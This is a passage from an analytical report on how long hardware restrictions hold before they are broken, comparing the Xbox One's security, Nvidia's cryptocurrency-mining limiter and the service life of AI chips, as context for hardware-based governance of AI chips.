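Even a small percentage of lost game sales is worth preventing on a successful console. If each of 150 million owners spent $300 on games, losing 1% of those sales would cost $450 million. Nintendo could have had good reason to spend heavily on a better lock for the Switch, even though the console succeeded with a broken one.

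## Xbox One: a lock that outlasted its console generation

The Xbox One's lock outlasted the console's generation. Microsoft launched the console in November 2013 and its successors, the Xbox Series X and Series S, in November 2020. Nobody publicly broke the lock's deepest layer of protection until March 2026, twelve years and four months after launch. More than six years before that break, Microsoft had publicly explained what the lock was meant to do.

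### A target of ten games

Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who began working on Xbox security in 2011, gave two public talks about the design in October 2019. In the abstract for one of them, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Chen promised to explain why the console had to withstand physical attacks. The attacker he had in mind was the console's owner, who may want to play copied games or cheat online, and who can open the machine and connect anything to it. 3mdeb, a firmware company whose founder spoke at the same event as Chen, wrote up the other talk in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which contrasts this with PC security, where the aim is to protect the owner from outsiders.

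According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack to be "more expensive than 10 games - about $600". This is a paraphrase by audience members and may not match Chen's words. They don't report how long the lock had to hold.

The figure makes most sense as a cost per console. Someone who would otherwise buy eight games at $60 gains nothing by spending $600 to copy them, but someone who would buy 25 saves $900. The target would deter most owners but not the keenest. The target also has to apply to the cheapest version of an attack that anyone can buy. An early chip for the first Xbox cost about $65, little more than the price of one game.

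Microsoft can't have invented the ten-game target to excuse the 2026 break, because it made the target public in 2019. But the console had been on sale for almost six years by 2019, so there is no public proof that Microsoft set the target before launch.

Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating system security, exaggerated when he told Branscombe (2020), in *Azure's Hardware Security Feature Takes Cues from Xbox One*, that if the Xbox isn't secure, "no-one is going to pay for video games". Most Switch owners kept paying for games after hackers broke that console's security.

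### Trusting only one chip

The designers trusted only the main processor. According to 3mdeb, they reasoned that its circuits were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable cost, but that the owner might control everything outside it. They therefore treated data from the disc drive, the hard drive, the flash memory and even the working memory as untrustworthy. They did not try to stop people willing to spend thousands of dollars on the tools chip makers use to analyse their own products.

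The Xbox One's design dealt with the exposed key and the vulnerable disc drive that had let attackers break the security of the two previous Xboxes. The factory put the keys inside the processor, and the hardware encrypted data in memory. Each game ran in its own compartment, separate from the software that controlled the system. During start-up, the console made each key available only at the stage that needed it.

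Microsoft expected some of these protections to fail. The abstract for *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026), the conference talk that revealed the break, describes how Microsoft separately protected the apps, the operating system and the hypervisor beneath them, using keys that changed between versions. Someone who broke one version still couldn't decrypt later updates and games. Fuses in the processor, which blow permanently, prevented owners from going back to an older version with a known flaw.

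Peter Waxman, who works on operating system security at Microsoft, described the same approach in *Pluton*, an episode of the company's Security Unlocked podcast about a security processor that grew out of the Xbox work. He said no security system is perfect, so "you have to design your system to be renewable".

Microsoft controlled the console's software and its online service, so it could release a fix itself and block anyone who hadn't installed it from playing online. The Blu-ray authority, by contrast, depended on player makers and disc factories to renew its keys.

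The exception was the first piece of start-up code. *Bootloaders*, by Emily and tuxuser, divides the security processor's start-up into three stages, only the first of which is permanently fixed in the chip at the factory. This stage has about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. Microsoft kept it small, added random delays to make attacks harder to time, and switched off the diagnostic signals that would have shown an attacker what the chip was doing. Every later check depended on this code, and no update could repair it.

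### The partial breaks of 2024

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit that gave users control of the part of the system that runs apps. De Meo notes in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that the exploit did not enable piracy, and that Microsoft already let owners control this area in developer mode, an official setting for running their own software. By mid-August, Microsoft had fixed the flaw and withdrawn the app people used to launch the exploit, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

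After Collateral Damage, other researchers found they could use a flaw in one game to copy other games off the console in readable form. Digital Trends reported that by September a program called XWine1 could run six Xbox One games fully on a PC. One of the people behind Collateral Damage later wrote in crtasm's thread on the technology forum Hacker News, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that neither developer had expected readable game files to be accessible. He still did not consider the exploit a proper hack of the console, because it had not reached the software that controls the whole system.

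Some game files leaked after ten years and eight months, although the exploit did not let owners play copied games on the console. Both copying methods worked only on certain versions of the system software. This is good evidence that the replaceable layers worked as intended, because attackers got through one and Microsoft could still repair it on consoles people already owned.

### The break of March 2026

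Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a much more serious attack at the RE//verse conference. He disturbed the processor's power supply at precise moments during start-up, making the chip skip or garble some instructions. This gave him control before the console had checked any of the software that loads later. The attack allows unapproved software to run at every level and gives access to the security processor, so attackers can decrypt games and system software.

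Microsoft can't repair the affected consoles, because the vulnerable code is part of the chip and the attack exploits how the chip behaves when its power is disturbed. Branscombe reported in 2020 that the Xbox One could detect interference with its voltage and would blow fuses to make itself unusable, but that protection evidently did not stop Gaasedelen.

The attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). It also requires several hardware modifications, and an ordinary owner would struggle to carry it out. Even with well-chosen settings, it succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

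TechSpot called the attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. It counts as a public break of the 2013 model because other skilled people can use the method. But the commercial damage depends on whether someone turns it into a product. One participant in crtasm's thread thought the attack could be built into a chip that worked every time the console started, if slowly. Microsoft could still try to detect modified consoles online, and would at least know they were 2013 models. Nobody can say whether the attack costs less than ten games until such a chip goes on sale.

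### Twelve years compared with seven

The lock on the 2013 model lasted about 1.8 times as long as the console's generation. The extra years matter because people keep buying games for an old console after its successor appears. Suppose, for illustration, that protectable game revenue rises steadily from zero for seven years and then declines exponentially with a value decay time of L years. If the peak rate is 1 per year, the first seven years bring in 3.5 and the later years bring in L. For a break at T years, with T at least 7, this gives:

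share protected = 1 − L · exp(−(T − 7)/L)/(3.5 + L)

| Date of break | Time since launch | Share protected, L = 2 years | L = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 (successor's launch, hypothetical) | 7 years | 64% | 54% |
| July 2024 (partial) | 10 years 8 months | 94% | 86% |
| March 2026 (2013 model) | 12 years 4 months | 97% | 92% |

On these assumptions, a lock that failed when the successor launched would have left at least a third of the value unprotected. The real curve may have peaked earlier, which would raise all the figures. The 2024 row counts the partial break as complete, so it understates how much value the lock protected.

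One commenter in the thread wrote that the project was a success once the lock had lasted a year, and a triumph once it had lasted the whole generation. Microsoft had announced neither target, but the Xbox One's lock outlasted both by years, so it succeeded by either standard. The choice would matter for a lock that had lasted eighteen months, which would meet the first target but not the second.

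### The PlayStation 4 as a comparison

Chen wrote in his abstract that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had both been on the market for close to six years without hackers being able to crack them "to enable piracy or cheating". This was wrong for the PlayStation 4. Hackers released one attack on the core of its operating system in December 2017 and another in May 2018, and owners used both to play copied games. These were partial breaks, because they worked only on consoles without Sony's latest updates. Chen may have meant that nobody could crack an up-to-date console, but his abstract doesn't make that distinction.

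Microsoft later made a narrower claim in its staff profile of Tony Chen, which described the Xbox One as the only console with such a long record of preventing piracy and cheating. The profile was still online in December 2025.

The PlayStation 4 is a useful comparison because it came out in the same month as the Xbox One, also had an AMD processor, and shared many of its games. Yet some PlayStation 4 owners could play copied games about four years after its release. Better security on the Xbox One is one possible explanation, but hackers also had different reasons to attack each console.

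### Whether anyone had a reason to attack

Many hackers want to run their own software and have no particular interest in copied games. The Xbox One's developer mode let them run such software with Microsoft's permission, including emulators, which imitate older consoles. A commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer saying that the company intended the mode to deter hacking. University of Waterloo lecture slides present it as a compromise that could delay hacks.

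The idea is older than the Xbox One, since Steil also uses it to explain why the PlayStation 3's security lasted so long. Microsoft took the opposite approach with the first Xbox. According to Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, the company designed a single security system to keep out Linux, unlicensed software and copied games. Hobbyists who only wanted Linux therefore had to defeat the same lock as pirates.

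Many Xbox One games were also available on PC, often in better quality, so people who wanted free games could more easily copy the PC version. Some commenters on Hacker News thought this was the main reason the console's security lasted. One wrote that the console's best protection was that nobody cared enough about it to hack it.

Another commenter disagreed, saying that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 "badly wanted to attack this system" and "were just outgunned". Neither commenter offered evidence, but the dates give some support to the second. Microsoft did not open developer mode to ordinary consoles until 2016, so developer mode can't explain why nobody broke the Xbox One in its first two years. The first two Xboxes and the Switch could all play copied games within two years of their release.

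A PC version is also little use to someone who has only a console, and developer mode did not let owners play copied games. PC versions and developer mode probably still reduced the number of attackers, though there is no count of how many people tried and gave up. Some may have succeeded and kept quiet, but Waxman argued that console hackers need to share information, which makes them easier to observe than criminals or governments.

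How the attacks happened is better evidence of the design's quality than how long the lock lasted. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, traces console modchips and other well-known cases to faulty implementation and poor security architecture. The Xbox One's designers avoided the mistakes that had made the earlier consoles easy to break, and the attack that eventually worked on the 2013 model was difficult and required physical access. Those facts hold however few people tried to break it. But the design alone doesn't explain the twelve years, and a company that copied it for a product more tempting to attackers could not expect the same result.

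Nintendo's Switch 2, released in June 2025, may be a better test. It also has elaborate protection against physical attacks, but Nintendo doesn't sell its own major games on PC, so pirates have a stronger reason to attack the console. One Hacker News commenter predicted that it would still be uncracked in 2035, while another expected it to be cracked in about a year.

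## Nvidia's mining limiter: a window closed by an outside event

From February 2021, Nvidia sold gaming graphics cards that ran at about half speed when mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. This limiter is the closest of the six cases to the restrictions proposed for AI chips, because it limited what a processor could compute. Unlike Microsoft, which chose when to replace the Xbox One, Nvidia had no control over how long its restriction needed to last. That depended on when Ethereum's developers chose to end mining, which they did in September 2022.

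### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Ethereum used to pay people, called miners, for contributing computing power. Their machines raced to find a code that the network would accept, and about every 13 seconds a winner received some Ether, Ethereum's currency. Miners commonly joined pools that split the rewards according to each member's hash rate, the speed at which a machine tries codes (Wilson 2022, *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*). A graphics card running at half its normal hash rate therefore earned about half as much.

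Miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards, which a chip shortage had already made scarce. On 18 February 2021, Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060, due a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate by around 50%. He said this would help cards reach gamers. Miners could instead buy a new product, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which had no display outputs.

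The limiter was part of the driver, the software through which a computer controls its graphics card. Because miners might alter the driver, Nvidia made the driver, the card's firmware and the chip check one another. Nvidia put no time limit on its promises about the limiter. It first claimed that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It then said, more carefully, that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that Nvidia also said going back to an older driver would not restore full speed.

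### A break that Nvidia published itself

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. The first solid evidence that owners could get past the limit appeared 18 days later, on 15 March, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). Nvidia had released a driver for developers that it said "inadvertently included code used for internal development". It withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. The three-way check didn't help, presumably because this was a genuine Nvidia driver.

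This break was partial because it did not work with the riser cables that large mining rigs use to connect many cards to one computer, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. The limiter evidently checked for several signs of a mining rig, including a narrow connection to the motherboard and the lack of a monitor, as Smith (2021) observed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. A hobbyist with one card could therefore mine at full speed, but the owner of a large rig would have had to rebuild it.

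Nvidia could not fix the cards it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 required a newer driver. Smith thought Nvidia had probably blown fuses in the chip to make it reject old firmware, much as Microsoft did with the Xbox One. From late May, Nvidia also applied the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that this would get gamers more cards "at better prices". In a test reported by TechPowerUp, a revised RTX 3060 managed about 21 million hashes per second (MH/s), compared with about 50 for an unrestricted one.

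### How miners recovered the lost speed

The revised limiter held for less than three months. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that a new version of the mining program NBMiner had raised restricted cards from 50% to 68–70% of their full mining speed. In October another program, T-Rex, let owners mine two cryptocurrencies at once, using the capacity that the limiter left idle.

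In December Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, nevertheless said that completely unlocking the cards would not be possible, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). Five months later, on 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most restricted cards, a date confirmed by The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The software was a pre-release version for Windows and worked only for Ethereum, according to Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. An independent test on an RTX 3080 Ti measured 117 MH/s, up from 85–88, but some owners of other cards saw no improvement, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

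Two cards launched in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter. By 19 May NiceHash's software could run them at 90% of full speed, as Harmer (2022) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*. Nvidia responded with a driver that restored the limit. A video showed an RTX 3060 running at 25 MH/s with the new driver, compared with 46 MH/s when unlocked. But owners could keep the old driver, as Murtaza (2022) pointed out in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*.

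On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, a system in which people earn rewards by putting up Ether as a deposit instead of running graphics cards. This change, known as the Merge, ended Ethereum mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose. In October, according to Shilov's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, a user reported that Nvidia's latest drivers no longer activated the limiter.

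### Scoring a lock that failed by degrees

The commercial window for this limiter was the period in which Ethereum mining was profitable, which lasted nearly 16 months for cards sold from late May 2021. Miners' demand for the cards did not depend on how long Nvidia sold them or how long people used them for gaming.

The August 2021 software was available to every miner but recovered only part of the lost speed, so a single break date cannot describe what happened in those months. The better measure is how much mining the limiter prevented, as a share of what it would have prevented if nobody had broken it.

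In a rough calculation, a miner runs at half speed for three months, at 70% for nine and at full speed for four. The miner loses the equivalent of 1.5 months of full-speed mining in the first period and 2.7 in the second, or 4.2 in total. With an unbroken limiter, the miner would have lost 8 months out of 16, so this one achieved about 53% of the intended suppression.

The table assumes that the first of these cards went on sale on 25 May 2021, because Nvidia said only "late May". The confirmed dates give almost the same result.

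| Period | Days | Mining speed | Full-speed days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May to 15 August 2021 | 82 | 50% | 41 |
| 15 August 2021 to 7 May 2022 | 265 | 70% | 79.5 |
| 7 May to 15 September 2022 | 131 | 100% | 0 |
| Total | 478 | | 120.5 |

An unbroken limiter would have cost 239 full-speed days, so the share achieved is 50%.

The result is much worse for the first RTX 3060s, at least for hobbyists who could use the leaked driver. Those cards were restricted for 18 of the 567 days between their launch and the Merge, or about 3%. The figure was about 58% for a card sold at the end of January 2022 with the third version of the limiter, because it ran at half speed until May and at 90% speed afterwards.

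Mining two currencies at once could lower the 50% figure. If it made up for the whole remaining loss from the start of October 2021, the limiter achieved only 23% of its intended suppression. The second currency probably earned less than Ether would have, so the true figure is presumably between 23% and 50%.

These figures describe what a card earned over the whole period, but Nvidia wanted to influence miners when they were deciding what to buy. A miner who bought a card in June 2021 and expected it to stay at half speed faced the full deterrent, even though the card later improved. By December, buyers knew they could get 70% of full speed from the first day. A card bought on 1 December was subject to only a third of the intended suppression before the Merge. Miners who expected a full unlock from the start would have been deterred less than any of these figures indicate.

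### Giving more weight to the profitable months

Mining earned much more per day in 2021 than in the summer of 2022. In March 2021 an RTX 3070 could earn a profit of over $180 a month, according to a calculator cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter*. In early September, Wilson put the same card's earnings at $7.42 a day, or about $223 a month, before electricity. By May 2022 cryptocurrency prices had fallen sharply, and Harmer wrote that higher energy prices had made mining uneconomical in many regions.

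To allow for this, give each period a weight w for the value of a day's mining, and write d for its length in days and s for the card's speed as a fraction of full speed:

share of intended suppression = Σ w · d · (1 − s) / Σ w · d · 0.5

If, as an illustration, each day after 7 May 2022 was worth 40% of an earlier day, the share rises from 50% to 60%. Even if those days were worth nothing, the share would be 69%. The next table compares the ways of counting.

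| Method | Share of intended suppression |
|---|---|
| Count the limiter as broken from August 2021 | 17% |
| Count it as intact until May 2022 | 73% |
| Count lost speed, with every day worth the same | 50% |
| Count lost speed, with days after 7 May 2022 worth 40% | 60% |
| Count lost speed, with revenue falling steadily to zero by the Merge | 68% |

The first two rows differ by a factor of four, although both are based on the same record. Nvidia's critics could quote the 17% and Nvidia the 73%, but neither figure reflects that the limiter partly worked for nine months.

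Revenue weights also leave out electricity, which a slowed card still uses. The restricted RTX 3060 in the test drew 119 watts, which would cost about $0.43 a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Wilson's September 2021 rates, its 21 MH/s brought in about $2.52 a day, compared with $6.00 at 50 MH/s. If both used the same power, the limiter reduced the owner's daily profit from $5.57 to $2.09. If mining revenue had then fallen by 80%, the profits would have been $0.77 and $0.08, making the restricted card barely worth running. By the summer of 2022 miners could disable the limiter, which might otherwise have driven many of them out.

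### What an earlier or later Merge would have changed

People had long expected Ethereum's switch, but nobody could be sure of the date. In December 2021 the Ethereum Foundation still expected it in the first half of 2022, according to Wilson. That estimate was at least two and a half months too early.

If the Merge had taken place at the end of March 2022, nobody would have fully unlocked the cards in time, and the limiter would have achieved 71% of its intended suppression. If the Merge had come a year later than it actually did, the figure would have been 29%. Both figures count every day equally and assume that Nvidia's engineers did the same work and miners broke the limiter on the same dates.

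Kress told investors in December 2021 that Ethereum's coming switch to proof of stake, the Merge, would help gamers, so Nvidia knew by then that the limiter might not have to hold much longer. That doesn't show Nvidia designed it to last until the Merge. Its only published claims were that people could not remove the limiter, and miners disproved those.

Some mining with graphics cards continued after the Merge, but the demand that had led Nvidia to build the limiter was largely gone. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) found that at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power was still running on other currencies, although mining was almost ten times less profitable. Some miners were speculating on future prices, and others used the heat from their cards. Two large companies, Hut8 and HIVE, moved their graphics cards to AI and other heavy computing.

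### Whether gamers got more cards or lower prices

Gamers still paid far more than list price while the limiter was at its strongest. Wilson collected prices for new cards from the resale site StockX between 3 June and 1 September 2021. The four models he studied sold for 154% to 257% of their launch prices. The RTX 3080, which launched at $699, averaged $1,661.

Wilson's model helps explain why halving the speed might not have been enough. In the model, the most a miner will pay for a card is proportional to its hash rate. The RTX 3080 and RTX 3060 Ti offered the most mining speed for the money, and their prices rose and fell with Ether's, which suggested to Wilson that miners were setting those prices. He used unrestricted speeds for both cards. Half of the RTX 3080's $1,661 price is about $830, which is still more than its list price. Half of the RTX 3060 Ti's average price is $513, against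 a list price of $399. Even at half speed, miners could have outbid a gamer who wanted to pay the list price.

A restricted RTX 3060 bought for its list price of $329 would have paid for itself in a little over five months at September 2021 rates. An unrestricted card would have taken two months, but the restricted card was still an attractive investment for someone who expected mining to continue for another year.

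Wilson's statistics are weak evidence about the limiter's effect, because he did not compare restricted with unrestricted cards. A 1% rise in Ether's price was associated with a 0.22% rise in the RTX 3080's resale price that summer. When he extended the data to December, the associated rise fell to 0.15%, and for the RTX 3060 Ti the link disappeared. He thought the approaching end of mining had weakened the link. That seems a more likely explanation than the growing number of restricted cards, because software had by then restored much of those cards' mining speed.

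Nvidia's shipment figures don't settle the matter either. Over 80% of the current-generation gaming cards it shipped in the quarter to 1 August 2021 had the limiter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this as a sign that most cards had gone to gamers, but the figure doesn't show who bought them. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* acknowledged that the company had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

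Some miners bought restricted cards. One who owned nearly 30 restricted RTX 3060s said he had chosen them because more were available, according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. Another used his to mine a currency the limiter did not affect. NiceHash said the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", but it sells mining software and has an interest in saying this.

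The same interviews contain weak evidence that the limiter had some effect. The second miner said he had bought restricted cards because resellers had already taken the unrestricted ones. If restricted cards were easier to find, buyers must have preferred unrestricted ones, and a gamer had a slightly better chance of getting a restricted card. Shilov similarly judged that the limiter made the cards somewhat less appealing to miners. Neither piece of evidence shows how many more cards reached gamers.

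Prices fell mainly in 2022, when the limiter was weakening. The Block described a steady decline since at least the start of the year, and Mann wrote in May that high-end cards were only just returning to list price. Supply was also improving, as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in remarks quoted by PC Gamer's *Nvidia's latest earnings report contains some good news for gamers*. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* attributes the fall in card prices to the crash in cryptocurrency prices and the Merge. The timing supports that view, although the limiter may still have kept cards from costing even more in 2021.

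### What Nvidia gained from separate mining cards

Nvidia slowed its gaming cards both to help gamers and to protect sales of its CMP mining cards, which would have been hard to sell to miners who could get unrestricted gaming cards at a reasonable price. Its best CMP model at launch, the 90HX, delivered 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 delivered 98 MH/s at 224 watts, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. AnandTech concluded that the mining cards made financial sense only if they were really cheap.

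The limiter reversed that comparison. At half speed and the same power, an RTX 3080 delivers 49 MH/s, or 0.22 MH/s per watt, which is worse than the 90HX's 0.27. The August 2021 software raised the RTX 3080 to 70% of full speed, or 69 MH/s and 0.31 MH/s per watt. This made the gaming card more efficient again, although the 90HX was still faster.

CMP revenue then dropped from $266 million in the quarter ending 1 August to $105 million and then $24 million in the following two quarters. The break may have contributed, but sales were already below the $400 million Nvidia had expected for the August quarter. Nvidia blamed that shortfall on reduced mining profitability, according to the earnings call in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

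The limiter's timing looks much better for CMP sales than for gamers. Nvidia earned about $550 million from CMP cards in the financial year, about three quarters of it in the two quarters before NBMiner's August release. It is unclear how much of this revenue depended on the limiter. The business was also small, and the $266 million it earned in one quarter was less than a tenth of Nvidia's gaming revenue for that quarter.

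Nvidia had pursued both aims before. It released a dedicated mining card, the P106-100, in June 2017 (*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, 2025). The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found, in its order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), that senior managers had wanted to capture demand from miners that year while protecting the gaming business and the supply of cards for gamers. The order fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors how much mining had contributed to the growth of its gaming revenue. Nvidia settled without admitting or denying the findings.

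Separate mining cards could also have protected Nvidia's later sales. When mining stops paying, miners sell their used gaming cards, which compete with new ones. A CMP card has no display outputs, so a gamer has little use for it. One of Shilov's readers thought this was the real reason for the limiter. If so, the limiter had to keep miners from buying gaming cards throughout the boom, and it did not. TechPowerUp reports that after the crash miners began flooding the market with used RTX 30 cards.

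## How long an AI chip stays worth restricting

Nvidia's mining limiter lost its purpose on the day Ethereum stopped rewarding miners. A restriction on AI chips is unlikely to lose its purpose so suddenly, because chips such as Nvidia's H100 stay useful to some users for years after better ones appear.

Some researchers want AI chips to have hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that report or limit where or how its owner uses it. The governance window, the counterpart of a game's commercial window, is the period in which such a restriction must hold for the policy behind it to work. Its length depends on how long the chips stay in use and how much an old chip can still contribute to what the policy is meant to prevent.

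### The planned-obsolescence argument

A hardware restriction doesn't have to last long if the chip's commercial window is short, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest it might be in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They warn that the longer a chip is in operation, the more time attackers have to find a way past its security. But if AI accelerators last about three years, or if a new generation arrives every two years, "an inbuilt planned obsolescence" limits the damage. If the maker also fixes the old flaws in each new generation, attackers have to start again.

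The researchers state both figures as assumptions, and their whole argument takes up one short paragraph. They join the figures with "or", but a three-year lifetime would take chips with a broken lock out of use, while a two-year upgrade cycle would only put a better lock on the chips sold next. Nintendo's revised processor, for example, protected later Switches and left the earlier ones open. The old chips become harmless only if their owners stop using them or newer chips make them unimportant.

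### What the two cited sources measured

O'Gara and colleagues cite two works for their figures. One is Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues' *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), a statistical study of hardware failures. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip from which most AI accelerators descend).

The three-year figure may come from an average in this study. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reads the study as showing that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years before failing, and infers a failure rate of roughly 0.3 per GPU per year. At that rate, almost 60% of GPUs would fail within three years. But *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the Titan data, counts first failures in only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (22%) over nearly seven years. The results probably differ because the 2.8-year average leaves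 out the GPUs that kept working, just as Denuvo's average left out uncracked games.

Titan ran for about 6.75 years, which adds up to roughly 126,000 years of operation across its GPUs. The 4,220 failures in that time work out to a little over 3% a year, about a tenth of the rate in GATE. The true figure may be higher, because SSH-Net covers only two kinds of failure in a cleaned set of records.

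Many of these failures also came from an unusual manufacturing defect. Wang, Oral and colleagues, in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, explain that silver sulphide formed on an unsuitable resistor until it broke the circuit, and the only remedy was to replace the GPU. The defect caused most of the large number of failures between late 2015 and early 2017. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study adds that heat and heavy use made failures more likely. A chip without that resistor could last much longer.

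Titan stayed in service from late 2012 until August 2019. According to Wang and colleagues, the share of jobs that used its GPUs peaked at 28% in 2018. Titan was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world when it retired. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) quotes its operations manager as saying its components were seven years old by then. A government laboratory is under less pressure than a cloud company to replace its machines, and Oak Ridge had to replace many GPUs while Titan was running. Even so, Titan is better evidence for a service life of six or seven years than for one of three.

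The other cited work, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is Meta's paper on a family of language models. It counts hardware interruptions to a training run but does not estimate how long a chip lasts. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. GPU failures caused 30.1% of them and GPU memory failures 17.2%, which together make about 198. If each of those 198 had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 8% of its GPUs a year. At that rate, 78% would still work after three years and 61% after six. The real losses were presumably smaller, since some faults clear when an engineer restarts or repairs the machine.

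Reliability has probably improved since then. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a run on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation had fallen from the most common cause to the fourth, and GPU memory faults had become the most common. Together, these two causes produced about one interruption a year for every 31 GPUs, or about 3% per GPU.

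Both training runs used fairly new chips for a short time, so they can't show whether failures become more common in a chip's fifth or sixth year. But none of this evidence suggests that a typical AI chip wears out after three years.

### Five or six years in company accounts

The largest buyers of AI chips publish estimates of how long their servers last. They spread the cost of each server over its expected useful life, recording a share each year as depreciation. A longer estimated life lowers the yearly charge and raises reported profit.

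Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all raised their estimates of how long servers stay useful from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to theCUBE Research. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) quotes Amazon's later announcement that it would cut the estimate for some servers and networking equipment back to five years from January 2025, because technology was developing faster. Meta lengthened its estimate in the same month. The table shows the estimates in mid-2026, with the Alphabet and Microsoft figures taken from 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*.

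| Company | Latest known change | Useful life in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shortened for some equipment, January 2025 | 5 years for that equipment |
| Meta | Lengthened for most servers, January 2025 | 5.5 years |
| Alphabet | Lengthened in the early 2020s | 6 years |
| Microsoft | Lengthened in the early 2020s | 6 years |

These estimates can change reported earnings by billions of dollars. Meta's change reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs, and added about $2.6 billion to earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows that Amazon had gained in the same way a year before its reversal, when it moved from five years to six and cut its 2024 depreciation by $3.2 billion. The estimates also cover ordinary servers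 and network equipment, which may last longer than AI chips.

Critics think companies depreciate their chips over too many years. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry estimates the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at only one to three years and attributes this to both rapid obsolescence and physical wear. The failure rates above give little support to physical wear as a cause, so a life that short would have to be due mainly to obsolescence.

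Part of the disagreement is about what "life" means. Fortune (2026) treats an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its depreciation, running costs and cost of capital. But an owner has reason to keep running a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run, because the purchase price is already spent. Suppose a $40,000 chip has a four-year accounting life, earns $8,000 a year and costs $2,000 a year to run. It is obsolete by Fortune's definition, since depreciation alone is $10,000 a year, but its owner would lose $6,000 a year by switching it off. So even if Burry and the Princeton researchers are right that AI chips are poor investments, people could still be using those chips long after a three-year lock had failed.

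A chip can also go on working after it is fully depreciated. Accounting life is therefore a rough guide to what companies expect, and it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the governance window.

### How quickly newer chips overtake old ones

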